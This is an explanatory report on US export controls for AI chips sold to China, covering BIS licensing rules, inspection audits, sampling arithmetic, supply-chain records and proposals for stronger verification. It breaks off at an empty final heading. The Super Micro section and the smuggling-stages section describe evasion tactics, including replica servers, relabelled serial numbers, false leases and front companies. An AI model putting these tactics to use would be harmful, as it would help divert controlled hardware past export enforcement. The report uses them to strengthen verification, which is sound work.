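# Inspecting and tracking AI chips, and whether checks built into the chips could replace it

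## Why do governments want to know where AI chips are?

An AI chip is a processor for training and running artificial-intelligence models. The best known are the data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the US company Nvidia, such as the H100, the H200 and the Blackwell series. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. To enforce the restriction, officials need to learn where chips end up after they are sold, and there are three broad ways to do so. An inspector can check in person, an auditor can follow the paperwork for each sale and shipment, or a server can send the chip a signal and estimate its distance from the delay in the reply. All three methods show where a chip is, but the restriction exists because of what certain buyers might do with the chips, so a chip's location is useful only as evidence about who the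 buyer is and what the chip is for.

### Why chips and not data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual argument for governing AI through its hardware. Developers build an AI system from three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data, algorithms and finished models are intangible. Anyone who has a copy can make another, and the first holder loses nothing, so a government has very few ways to keep them from someone. Compute comes from machines that somebody must manufacture, ship, install and supply with electricity. Controlling or monitoring those machines to steer AI development is called compute governance.

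They argue that four properties make this practical. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data center that uses a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller or a state can physically keep them from someone. Compute is quantifiable, so officials can count chips and add up their rated performance. The supply chain is extremely concentrated, as a few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits onto silicon.

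Of these properties, concentration probably helps most with tracking, since a record can start at the few companies that first handle the chips. Detectability helps least, because it is a property of the data center and not of the chip. A pallet of servers can be hidden without much difficulty during shipping, even if it is going to a hall of ten thousand GPUs that would be hard to hide.

Sastry and colleagues also give reasons for caution. Some dangerous systems, such as specialized models for military use, may need little compute and would escape this kind of control. Progress in algorithms and hardware can weaken it over time. Restrictions give buyers a motive to evade them, and monitoring can expose private or commercial information and concentrate power. As a partial remedy, they propose governing only industrial-scale computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,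 adds that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated long enough for engineers to develop and deploy stronger controls inside the hardware.

### How an export license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations sort goods into numbered classes. Broadly, class 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and class 4A090 covers the computers and servers that contain them. Whether a chip falls into 3A090 depends on performance thresholds rather than its brand name. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can carry out per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

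BIS decides whether an export needs a license by considering the item's class together with where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A license is permission for a specified transaction. For some combinations, BIS instead offers a license exception, a standing permission that exporters may use without applying if they meet its terms. A license application identifies the goods and their quantity, the consignee (the party that takes delivery), the end user, the destination and the intended use. BIS and other agencies then review the application under a published policy. They almost always refuse applications under a presumption of denial, but may decide either way under case-by-case review.

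Export rules continue to apply to a chip after its first sale. A later shipment to another country (a reexport) or a handover to another party in the same country (an in-country transfer) may need its own license, and foreign firms that resell chips are liable too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the government's phrase for this, "the law follows the goods". The original seller, whether Nvidia or a company that builds servers from its chips, is liable for what a reseller does only if it had "knowledge" of the reseller's intention. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a transaction has warning signs, the seller must inquire and cannot protect itself by declining to look.

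Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place, owner or use that its export authorization does not allow. It can happen long after a lawful first sale. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the license applications and export filings BIS holds add up what exporters have shipped. These records do not show which chips a given facility has today, so enforcement needs another way to find them.

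### The US rules on sales to China

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first broad controls on October 7, 2022, when it changed its regulations on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing, citing national security. It revised the computing controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). License applications to export high-end AI chips to China faced a presumption of denial. The controls also came to restrict sales to companies elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or Macau, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

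In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers with different license requirements. In May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, but the text remained in the regulations, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

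BIS then opened a narrow route to China on January 15, 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second get case-by-case review when they go from the United States to end users in China or Macau. Nvidia's H200 and its rival AMD's MI325X fall under both limits. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

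- the sales will not delay orders from US customers or take foundry capacity away from them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States;
- the transaction does not breach the controls on military and other prohibited users and uses;
- the consignee screens its own customers, so that no prohibited party gains remote access;
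- an independent US laboratory has tested the chips, by sample, before each shipment leaves.

The exporter must also list any remote users who are in China or seven other named places, or whose ultimate parent company is in one of them. The White House had announced a separate 25 percent tariff the day before. It applies to chips of the same performance when they enter the United States, with exemptions for domestic use.

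More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial, and so do reexports to China from third countries. A Chinese company may obtain H200s for a data center in China, but an application to ship the same chips to its subsidiary in Singapore faces a presumption of denial.

Sales under the new policy began slowly. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then grew, and Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, however, the company said that it was no longer shipping them and gave no public reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Beijing has also imposed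 limits, and around 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Washington has approved nearly 880,000 chips, over 30 percent of them destined for firms on a Pentagon list of companies linked to the Chinese military, according to House committee records described in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

The latest rule change took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS regards as diversion risks, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with US headquarters. They also need a license to send them to a data center anywhere if they know it will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That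 is the capacity of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two law firms have summarized the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list withdrawal of the January policy among the changes, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), dated December 1, does not include it in the highlights. So as of early December 2026, the license route for H200-class chips appears to remain legally open, but the main company that could use it has stopped doing so. The November rule is interim, and BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027.

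### From a chip's place to its use

Most of these rules depend at some point on a country, and enforcement relies on inferring a chip's use from its location. The location indicates which jurisdiction the chip is in, and therefore which companies and agencies could hold it and which state has power over them or could hold it itself. The holder, in turn, suggests how the chip is used. An H100 in Shenzhen is under Chinese law, probably held by a Chinese organization, and therefore more likely than one in Texas to be used for the Chinese military or a Chinese company's most advanced models.

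A chip's location is better evidence of who owns it than of what it is used for. Chips in a Shenzhen building are certainly in China and probably belong to a Chinese organization. It is much less safe to assume that chips in Singapore do not, so BIS looks at headquarters and ultimate parents as well as the shipping address. Location can't show whether a processor is training a shopping website's recommendation system or a model for military planning, since the same processor can do either. BIS makes this distinction in the November rule, which exempts commercial recommender systems from the data-center control.

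How much an official can infer from a chip's location also depends on how strict the export rules are. When all license applications to export high-end chips to China faced a presumption of denial, an official who found a newly made H200 there had good reason to suspect a breach, whatever it was being used for. Since January 2026, the same discovery has been much weaker evidence, because the chip may have arrived under a license. The official now has to match its serial number to a shipment and check that the company holding it is the one BIS approved.

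Avellar and Grunewald distinguish three things that an enforcer may want to verify. End-location verification checks whether a chip has stayed in the place or country that its authorization allows. End-user verification checks whether the organization that buys the chip, or gains access to its computing power, is legitimate. End-use verification checks whether anyone is using that computing power for a prohibited purpose.

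A chip can pass any one of these tests of location, user and use, and still fail another. Suppose an exporter ships servers to a data center in Germany and they stay there. If the company that owns them is a front for a Chinese military institute, they pass the location test but fail the user test. If the owner is a genuine German firm that runs simulations for a foreign weapons program, they fail only the use test. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, chips already installed abroad can also come to need a new authorization without being moved, because the data center has begun renting their capacity to different customers.

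Knowing where a chip is cannot help enforce export rules that depend on who owns a company. One such rule is the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published in September 2025. It extends the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they own a stake of 50 percent or more. BIS then suspended the rule during trade talks with China and moved its effective date to November 10, 2026. In mid-2026, Miller & Chevalier expected the rule to apply from that date unless the talks delayed it again.

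Enforcers still concentrate on location, seemingly because it is easier to check than users or uses. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten verification methods that the government could put in place within about a year. Of the six that check location, they rate three as highly effective: on-site inspections, short-notice requests to send back a randomly chosen chip, and timing a chip's replies to trusted servers. They rate none of the four methods for checking users or uses above medium, and they rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as low. These ratings are two researchers' judgments, not measured detection rates, and two of the three highly rated location methods are not yet used for export controls. The ratings are plausible, though, because an inspector can read a server's serial number directly but learns its purpose from what the customer declares.

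According to Ansari, the controls on 3A090 and 4A090 items depend on abilities they don't provide: verifying users and uses after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power or assembling it from weaker chips. Rental may be the largest gap. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented overseas data centers by the end of 2027, compared with 7 percent from smuggled chips.

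Some engineers would put the check inside the hardware, in a tamper-protected device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) that tests whether a chip's workload follows the current rules. Contrary to the arguments above, a 2024 memo on the idea claims that if chips could check compliance themselves, governments would need no registries, geolocation or inspections, and might not have to find the chips at all.

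## How do physical inspections work, and how much can they cover?

The most direct way to find out whether a chip is where it should be is to send someone to look. BIS calls these visits end-use checks. Officials carry out pre-license checks before export to find out whether the buyer is a genuine business, and post-shipment verifications after export to find out whether the goods arrived and what the buyer is doing with them. The flexHEG memo claims that self-checking chips would end the need for such visits.

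### How a post-shipment verification works

At BIS, export compliance specialists choose which shipments to check, and export control officers, most of them stationed abroad, make the visits. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes the process in its review of checks related to Russia and Belarus. A specialist searches shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for high-risk goods, buyers or destinations, then submits a choice for approval. The specialist also tries to get the paperwork from the exporter: the license and its conditions, the invoice, the carrier's record of the shipment and, if possible, pictures of the product. Without these, the officer may not know exactly what to look for.

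BIS then arranges the visit through the US embassy and the foreign government, and notifies that government, the company or both that a check is coming. Some notice is hard to avoid, because a US official needs consent to enter a foreign company's building. But notice gives a dishonest owner time to prepare.

On site, the officer accounts for the goods, checks that their use matches the license, and collects evidence such as photographs. The officer recommends one of three ratings in a trip report, and a supervisor at BIS makes the final decision.

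- **Favorable:** the end user is complying fully with the license and the regulations. BIS takes no further action.
- **Unfavorable:** there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion. The specialist must open an investigative lead and add the parties to an internal watch list, so that their future license applications get closer screening.
- **Unverified:** the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or nobody could find it. The specialist must add the parties to the watch list and may nominate them for the Unverified List, a public list of foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm.

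A company with something to hide therefore does better to refuse entry than to let an officer find an empty room, because refusal leads to an unverified rating, which does not require an investigative lead. This makes follow-up on unverified checks important, but the auditors found that BIS often neglected it.

### What two audits found in 2026

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, while exporters sent 9,349,553 shipments there. That is about one check for every 14,600 shipments. The annual rate ranged from about one in 32,600 in 2022 to one in 8,000 in 2023.

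Those totals include exports of every kind, and BIS objected to a similar comparison in the May audit. It argued that most US exports lie outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, do not justify a national-security inspection. The objection is fair, and neither audit gives a separate coverage rate for AI chips. In the last two of the five years, BIS also refused nearly all applications to send high-end chips to China, which left few lawful shipments to verify there. Any useful checks on those chips would have taken place in other countries, where smugglers might have been buying them for resale.

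The checks that BIS approved but did not finish are harder to excuse. Of the 642 verifications, 99 had stayed open for months or years. BIS never carried out 23 of these, which involved goods worth $1.75 million in total. The public version of the audit blacks out what the goods were. In most of the other 76 cases, an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows ten days for this when the result is favorable and five when it is not. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

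Because of these delays, specialists had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list in 13 cases and had not opened an investigative lead in five. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the agency's case-management system cannot send reminders about overdue checks. BIS disputed the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of it, but accepted both of the audit's recommendations.

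The May audit found that most of the eight specialists who choose targets did not know about or use the main document that sets out BIS's priorities. One searched transactions from the previous 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None prepared a risk assessment. They sifted millions of shipping records largely by hand, and a senior BIS official compared the job to "finding a needle in a haystack". The central system lacked supporting records or evidence for 111 of the 157 checks that the auditors examined. For seven of those 111, the specialists could not find any documents, including the officer's trip report.

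BIS conducted 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. It rated 544 favorable, 38 (5.6 percent) unfavorable because they showed signs of a violation, and 94 (13.9 percent) unverified because the officer could not complete the check. BIS cites the combined share of nearly 20 percent as proof that the checks work, although most of those checks were unverified. These percentages are not estimates of how much diversion there is, because the specialists picked shipments that already looked risky.

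Follow-up was weak here too. Specialists opened no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. They left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off the watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. They added one party 706 days after BIS closed the check.

BIS attributes part of the problem to its small staff. In its reply to the May audit, BIS said it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations worldwide during the audit period. Two special agents based in the United States made extra trips. BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks of all kinds over those two fiscal years. If the 11 officers had done all of them, each would have completed about 136 a year, or more than two a week, in addition to traveling and writing reports.

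Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that Congress approved an additional $44 million for BIS and provided for new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, enough to double the number of people working on export controls. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap between the agency's resources and its task. If BIS doubled the 174 verifications it approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, it would still check about one export in 5,100.

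The Office of Inspector General also wanted BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary target would push officers to rush their visits. The office replied that BIS already sets itself annual targets for end-use checks, and asked it to reconsider.

### How many chips does an inspector need to check?

Inspectors can calculate how many chips to check in a single stock. Suppose a data center has declared a large number of chips, and a fraction *p* of them are missing. An inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random from the declared list and asks to see those chips. The probability that all *n* are present is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5 percent of the declared chips are missing, 59 checks bring this probability to 95 percent. If only 1 percent are missing, reaching the same probability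 takes 299 checks.

An inspector needs to check only slightly more chips at a site with a hundred thousand than at one with a thousand, so sampling saves the most work at very large sites.

An inspector needs more checks if the owner has replaced each missing chip with a replica that might pass inspection. If a replica passes with probability *f*, each random check reveals a missing chip with probability *p*(1 − *f*) instead of *p*. When replicas pass 80 percent of the time, detecting a 5 percent shortfall takes as many checks as detecting a 1 percent shortfall without replicas.

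| Share of declared chips missing | Chance that a replica passes | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | no replicas | 59 |
| 1% | no replicas | 299 |
| 5% | 80% | 299 |
| 1% | 80% | 1,497 |
| 100% | 80% | 14 |

In the last row, an inspector facing a warehouse full of fakes needs only 14 checks, but the formula assumes that each fake has a separate chance of fooling the inspector. In practice, the fakes may all be alike, and the inspector may examine them all in the same way. If the first one passes, the rest probably will too, so a larger sample helps little and the inspector needs a better test.

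A clean result also doesn't rule out missing chips. If 59 randomly chosen chips are all genuine, the inspector can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent are missing, but in a hall of 10,000 that could still be several hundred chips. If the inspector does find that a chip is missing, the sample gives only a rough idea of how many others are.

This guarantee holds only if inspectors choose chips at random. BIS targets suspicious shipments, which makes sense for an agency that has few officers and wants to catch violators, but favorable results from those checks are little evidence about the shipments it did not select. Inspections also require more visits when the chips are spread across many buildings. An officer can check 59 chips at one data center in a single visit, but might need 59 visits if they were spread among small resellers.

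The idea of inspecting AI chips at random goes back at least to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed a way to verify compliance with rules about training large models. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network in its memory, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the records. A large training run uses many chips for a long time, so even a modest sample would have a good chance of including one used in the run. An inspector enforcing export rules has a simpler question to answer and could use the same kind of sampling without the snapshots.

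Either kind of inspector has to know which chips to sample from. BIS knows what exporters have shipped, but its general recordkeeping rules do not require foreign data centers to keep inventory logs. Only Data Center Validated End Users, which are facilities BIS has approved in advance, must keep them, and they also report to BIS twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the logging requirement to others. They add that a visit can be useful even without a list, because an inspector who knows roughly how many chips a company bought will notice if its building could not hold them.

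### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with smuggling AI servers to China, and the case shows how someone might defeat an inspection. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro Computer. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The account below is the prosecution's, from *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

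Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, from which they went to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

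Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious. As the orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases. The leases suggested that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying. An inspector without a list of serial numbers should ask whether a buyer has that much space, and the false leases would have indicated that Company-1 did.

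The defendants and their associates also allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. They used some of these in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Before the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification that December, Sun and another broker unpacked replicas and used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the machines and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them as they repacked the replicas in Super Micro's packaging. Avellar and Grunewald add that, according to the indictment, one of the defendants attended the inspection posing as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

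Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which has said its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

Prosecutors describe the December display as an attempt to pass the inspection but don't say whether it succeeded. The case suggests that an inspector who only reads serial numbers is checking the labels, not the servers. A complete list of serial numbers and a random sample would not have helped, because every number on the list could have had a matching box in the warehouse. The Commerce Department's inspection also took place about seven months after the $510 million worth of servers had gone to China, so a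 more careful officer could have gathered evidence of the loss but not prevented it.

Inspections may well have missed other schemes. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has said he fears the smuggling the agency catches is "just the tip of the iceberg" (quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Cotton, 2026).

### Making inspections harder to fool

Avellar and Grunewald draw simple lessons from the case. The company should give inspectors its representatives' names and credentials in advance, so that inspectors can check them against the people they meet. Inspectors should also look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and make sure the equipment works. The strongest test they suggest is to switch on a sample of the chips and verify each one's identity using a secret key stored inside it, a process called attestation. A dummy server would fail this test because it has no working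 chip.

That test takes more time and skill than reading a label, and the chip must be running in a server with power and cooling. Servers in sealed boxes in a warehouse can't be tested as they are. An inspector could insist on unpacking and running a few, or could treat a large stock that has sat unused for months as a warning sign. Attestation also proves only that the chip was there that day. A company with several weeks' notice could bring chips back for the visit and send them away afterwards.

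BIS has too few people to do this everywhere, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that it accredit private auditors to do some of the work. No such scheme exists yet. The allegation about a friendly auditor suggests that BIS, not the company under inspection, should choose the auditor.

Cameras could reduce inspectors' travel. In one version, a data center installs fixed cameras, and an auditor watches the footage through an encrypted connection that the auditor controls. Each camera signs its footage with a key stored in its hardware and, ideally, adds the time and place. Each camera is also in view of at least one other, which would record anyone tampering with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material around the world, already uses cameras in housings that show signs of tampering. United Nations inspectors also installed remote-controlled cameras at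 missile-engine test stands in Iraq.

IAEA-grade cameras are not sold commercially, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the commercial model they looked at records its location. They worry most that convincing AI-generated video could replace the feed from a real data center. One defense would be to surround the equipment with laser scanners, as in some nuclear verification, so that a cheater would have to fool the cameras and the scanners at once. But a video's signature shows only which camera filmed it, so footage of well-made replicas would still carry a valid signature if a genuine camera filmed them.

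The second version replaces fixed cameras with one that an employee carries through the building while an auditor gives instructions over a live link. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack, find a chip by its serial number, or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. Unpredictable requests make it hard to use a recording or generate a fake in time. They are less useful against a real room full of dummy hardware, since the auditor cannot touch anything, but asking the employee to open the servers would expose a crude copy. Avellar and Grunewald rate both video methods as medium in effectiveness, below in-person visits.

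Another proposal is to have owners send their chips to an inspector. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry of chips and order the owners to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within, say, 24 to 48 hours, using an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL. Staff there would examine each chip and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation. The short deadline helps show that the chip was already in the country, and the carrier requirement makes it harder to send one secretly from somewhere else.

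Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would disrupt data centers very little, because data centers already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year, and Avellar and Grunewald say return requests would add only a small fraction to this. That is true if BIS samples a whole fleet. In a fleet of 500,000 chips, operators would replace about 2,250 a year anyway, so 299 return requests would add roughly an eighth. But the burden would be much larger if BIS wanted the same assurance about each site. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a 5 percent shortfall at a data center with 2,000 chips, BIS would have to request 59 of them, more than six times the nine that the data center would normally replace in a year.

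A smuggler who could still get hold of a diverted chip might also return it before the deadline, since a flight from southern China to Singapore takes only a few hours. That would be hard to keep up if someone else now owned the chips and BIS made repeated requests. The smuggler might instead send a replica, or another chip with a false serial number, so embassy staff would need training, secure storage and a way to test what they receive. Because of the expense, Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

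### Chips that nobody has declared

All of these methods start from a site or chip that someone has reported to the government. An unlisted chip cannot be selected, however large the sample, and nobody will point a camera at a data center they do not know exists.

The IAEA's early nuclear safeguards concentrated on routine inspections of particular facilities. Avellar and Grunewald note that this approach contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Inspectors could confirm what Iraq had declared, but the weapons work was undeclared. The agency later moved to what it calls a state-level approach, which uses a broad range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities to decide what to inspect and how closely.

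Officials could similarly combine chip inspections with other evidence that might reveal an unknown data center or an unexplained purchase. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas a country may be able to build uranium enrichment equipment in secret. Officials could use these companies' production records to work out how many chips should exist, then compare that total with the number that owners have declared. Shavit's proposal likewise includes monitoring the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of chips without the inspectors' knowledge.

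## How are chips followed through the supply chain, and how do they leave it?

Each company that buys, ships or stores a controlled chip makes some record of it, so paperwork could cover every chip from the factory onward, whereas an inspection covers one building on one day. An auditor can put these records in order to establish a chain of custody, the documented sequence of parties that have held the chip from manufacturer to final facility. But the records are scattered among many companies, often abroad, and smugglers write some of them.

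### The papers that follow a shipment

Some data centers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy servers from a builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or from a reseller that gets its stock from a distributor. Avellar and Grunewald name only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. The resellers these distributors supply are much smaller, more numerous and spread all over the world.

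Suppose a US builder puts 400 Nvidia GPUs into 50 servers. A US distributor exports them to a reseller in Malaysia, which sells them to a data center there. The trade would produce roughly these records:

| Step | Main records | Who normally holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells the GPUs to the server builder | Purchase order, invoice | The two companies |
| The builder sells the servers to the distributor | Purchase order, invoice | The two companies |
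| The distributor gets permission to export | License, buyer's end-use statement | The distributor and BIS |
| The distributor declares the shipment | Electronic export filing | The distributor and several US agencies |
| A carrier moves the servers | Air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data | The carrier and its customers |
| The reseller takes delivery | Warehouse receiving report, inventory log | The reseller |
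| The reseller sells to the data center | Invoice, intake record | The two companies |

The end-use statement is the buyer's declaration of who will use the servers and for what. Before the servers leave the country, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details through the government's Automated Export System, which returns a transaction number as proof of filing. BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can see the filing, but it is not public. The carrier then issues an air waybill for air freight or a bill of lading for sea freight, which lists the contents and the parties.

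Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors trace a random sample of chips through these papers. An auditor would first check that the license, export filing, purchase order, invoice and end-use statement agree on the parties, quantities and destination. The auditor would then use the tracking data, waybill and warehouse records to check that the goods moved as declared. If the invoice covers 50 servers and the warehouse received 30, the auditor would need an explanation for the other 20. BIS already has authority to make these comparisons, but it is unclear how systematically it does so.

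US officials can see much less once the servers reach the reseller. If the reseller sells them to another Malaysian company, the sale produces an invoice but no US export filing, because nothing has left the United States. The reseller may still need a license, but BIS will learn of the sale only if the reseller applies for one, someone reports the sale, or an officer visits. US officials may need help from the Malaysian authorities to examine the reseller's books. BIS can itself impose a civil penalty on a foreign company, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and then extradition.

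Even for a chip's first export, BIS mostly has quantities and names. Companies usually hold the serial numbers that distinguish one H200 from another, so officials who find a chip in Shenzhen may need several firms' help to work out who last held it lawfully.

For these reasons, Avellar and Grunewald do not think anyone could follow every chip through every sale. They see document checks mainly as a way to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. They rate these checks low in effectiveness because a determined buyer can forge papers or hide behind a complicated corporate structure.

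### What a seller has to find out

US rules leave much of the checking to sellers. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a seller looks into who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. Exporters typically collect a company's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, and some compare these with the local business registry. They can also search US government lists, such as the Entity List of companies subject to special license requirements. A list search will catch a listed company that buys in its own name, but not one that buys through a new shell company.

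BIS therefore tells sellers to watch for red flags, meaning circumstances that suggest a false buyer or purpose. For example, an order might be far larger than the buyer's business could use, or the equipment might not suit its stated destination. In May 2025 BIS issued red flags specific to AI chips and data centers. According to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, one is a customer whose building lacks the power, cooling or space for the servers it ordered. The firm also advises banks to look for payments from companies that do not appear in the shipping documents, and for new companies that start moving large sums soon after an export rule changes.

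Under the legal "knowledge" standard, a seller that ignores a red flag may be liable if the chips are later diverted. It also cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips. But if there is no red flag, the seller can generally accept the buyer's account. A server builder that makes reasonable inquiries about a distributor is therefore not liable if a reseller two sales later secretly sends the servers to China.

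This gives sellers good reason to investigate their direct customers but little reason to investigate anyone further down the supply chain. A builder that traced its servers through every later sale would have to pay for the tracing and might learn something that obliged it to drop a large customer. In October 2026, US officials had reportedly identified gaps in Nvidia's own due diligence, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026).

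Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to be required to investigate further in high-risk cases, identifying the people who ultimately own the buyer, each owner's share, and the address of each facility that will house the chips. Accredited auditors would check the exporters' work. BIS could also compare exporters' KYC reports with license and shipment records to find any large customers they failed to report.

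They rate both the deeper checks and the audits as medium in effectiveness. Software can search corporate records for hidden owners, but it will miss any that aren't in its database. A KYC check also happens before the sale, so it cannot show what a genuine buyer does with the chips a year later.

### Where chips leave the lawful trade

Harithas, in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, divides smuggling into four stages:

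- initial procurement, in which someone obtains the chips from a seller;
- evasion of customs controls, in which the smugglers get past the checks on what is being exported and to whom;
- port exit, in which the goods leave the exporting country;
- transshipment, in which they pass through another country on the way to the prohibited buyer.

Harithas identifies 11 tactics across these stages and argues that officials underestimate smuggling partly because they consider each tactic separately. Combining tactics makes a scheme harder to detect. For example, if a front company has bought the servers, the purchase order, invoice and customs declaration can all name the same false customer, so a customs officer who compares them will find no mismatch.

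Most of his remedies apply to the early stages. The US government would certify chip distributors and require them to use preapproved logistics companies, with digital waybills that are harder to falsify than paper ones. The logistics company would have to tell BIS about any consignment that had not reached its recipient within a set time, so that BIS could make a quick spot check.

Tracking shipments by waybill would help catch one that disappears on the way. It would be less useful for catching a shipment that arrives on time and leaves again a month later, because the waybill would show a completed delivery. Several of the largest known cases allegedly involved goods that reached Southeast Asia before moving on to China.

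### Estimates of how many chips reached China

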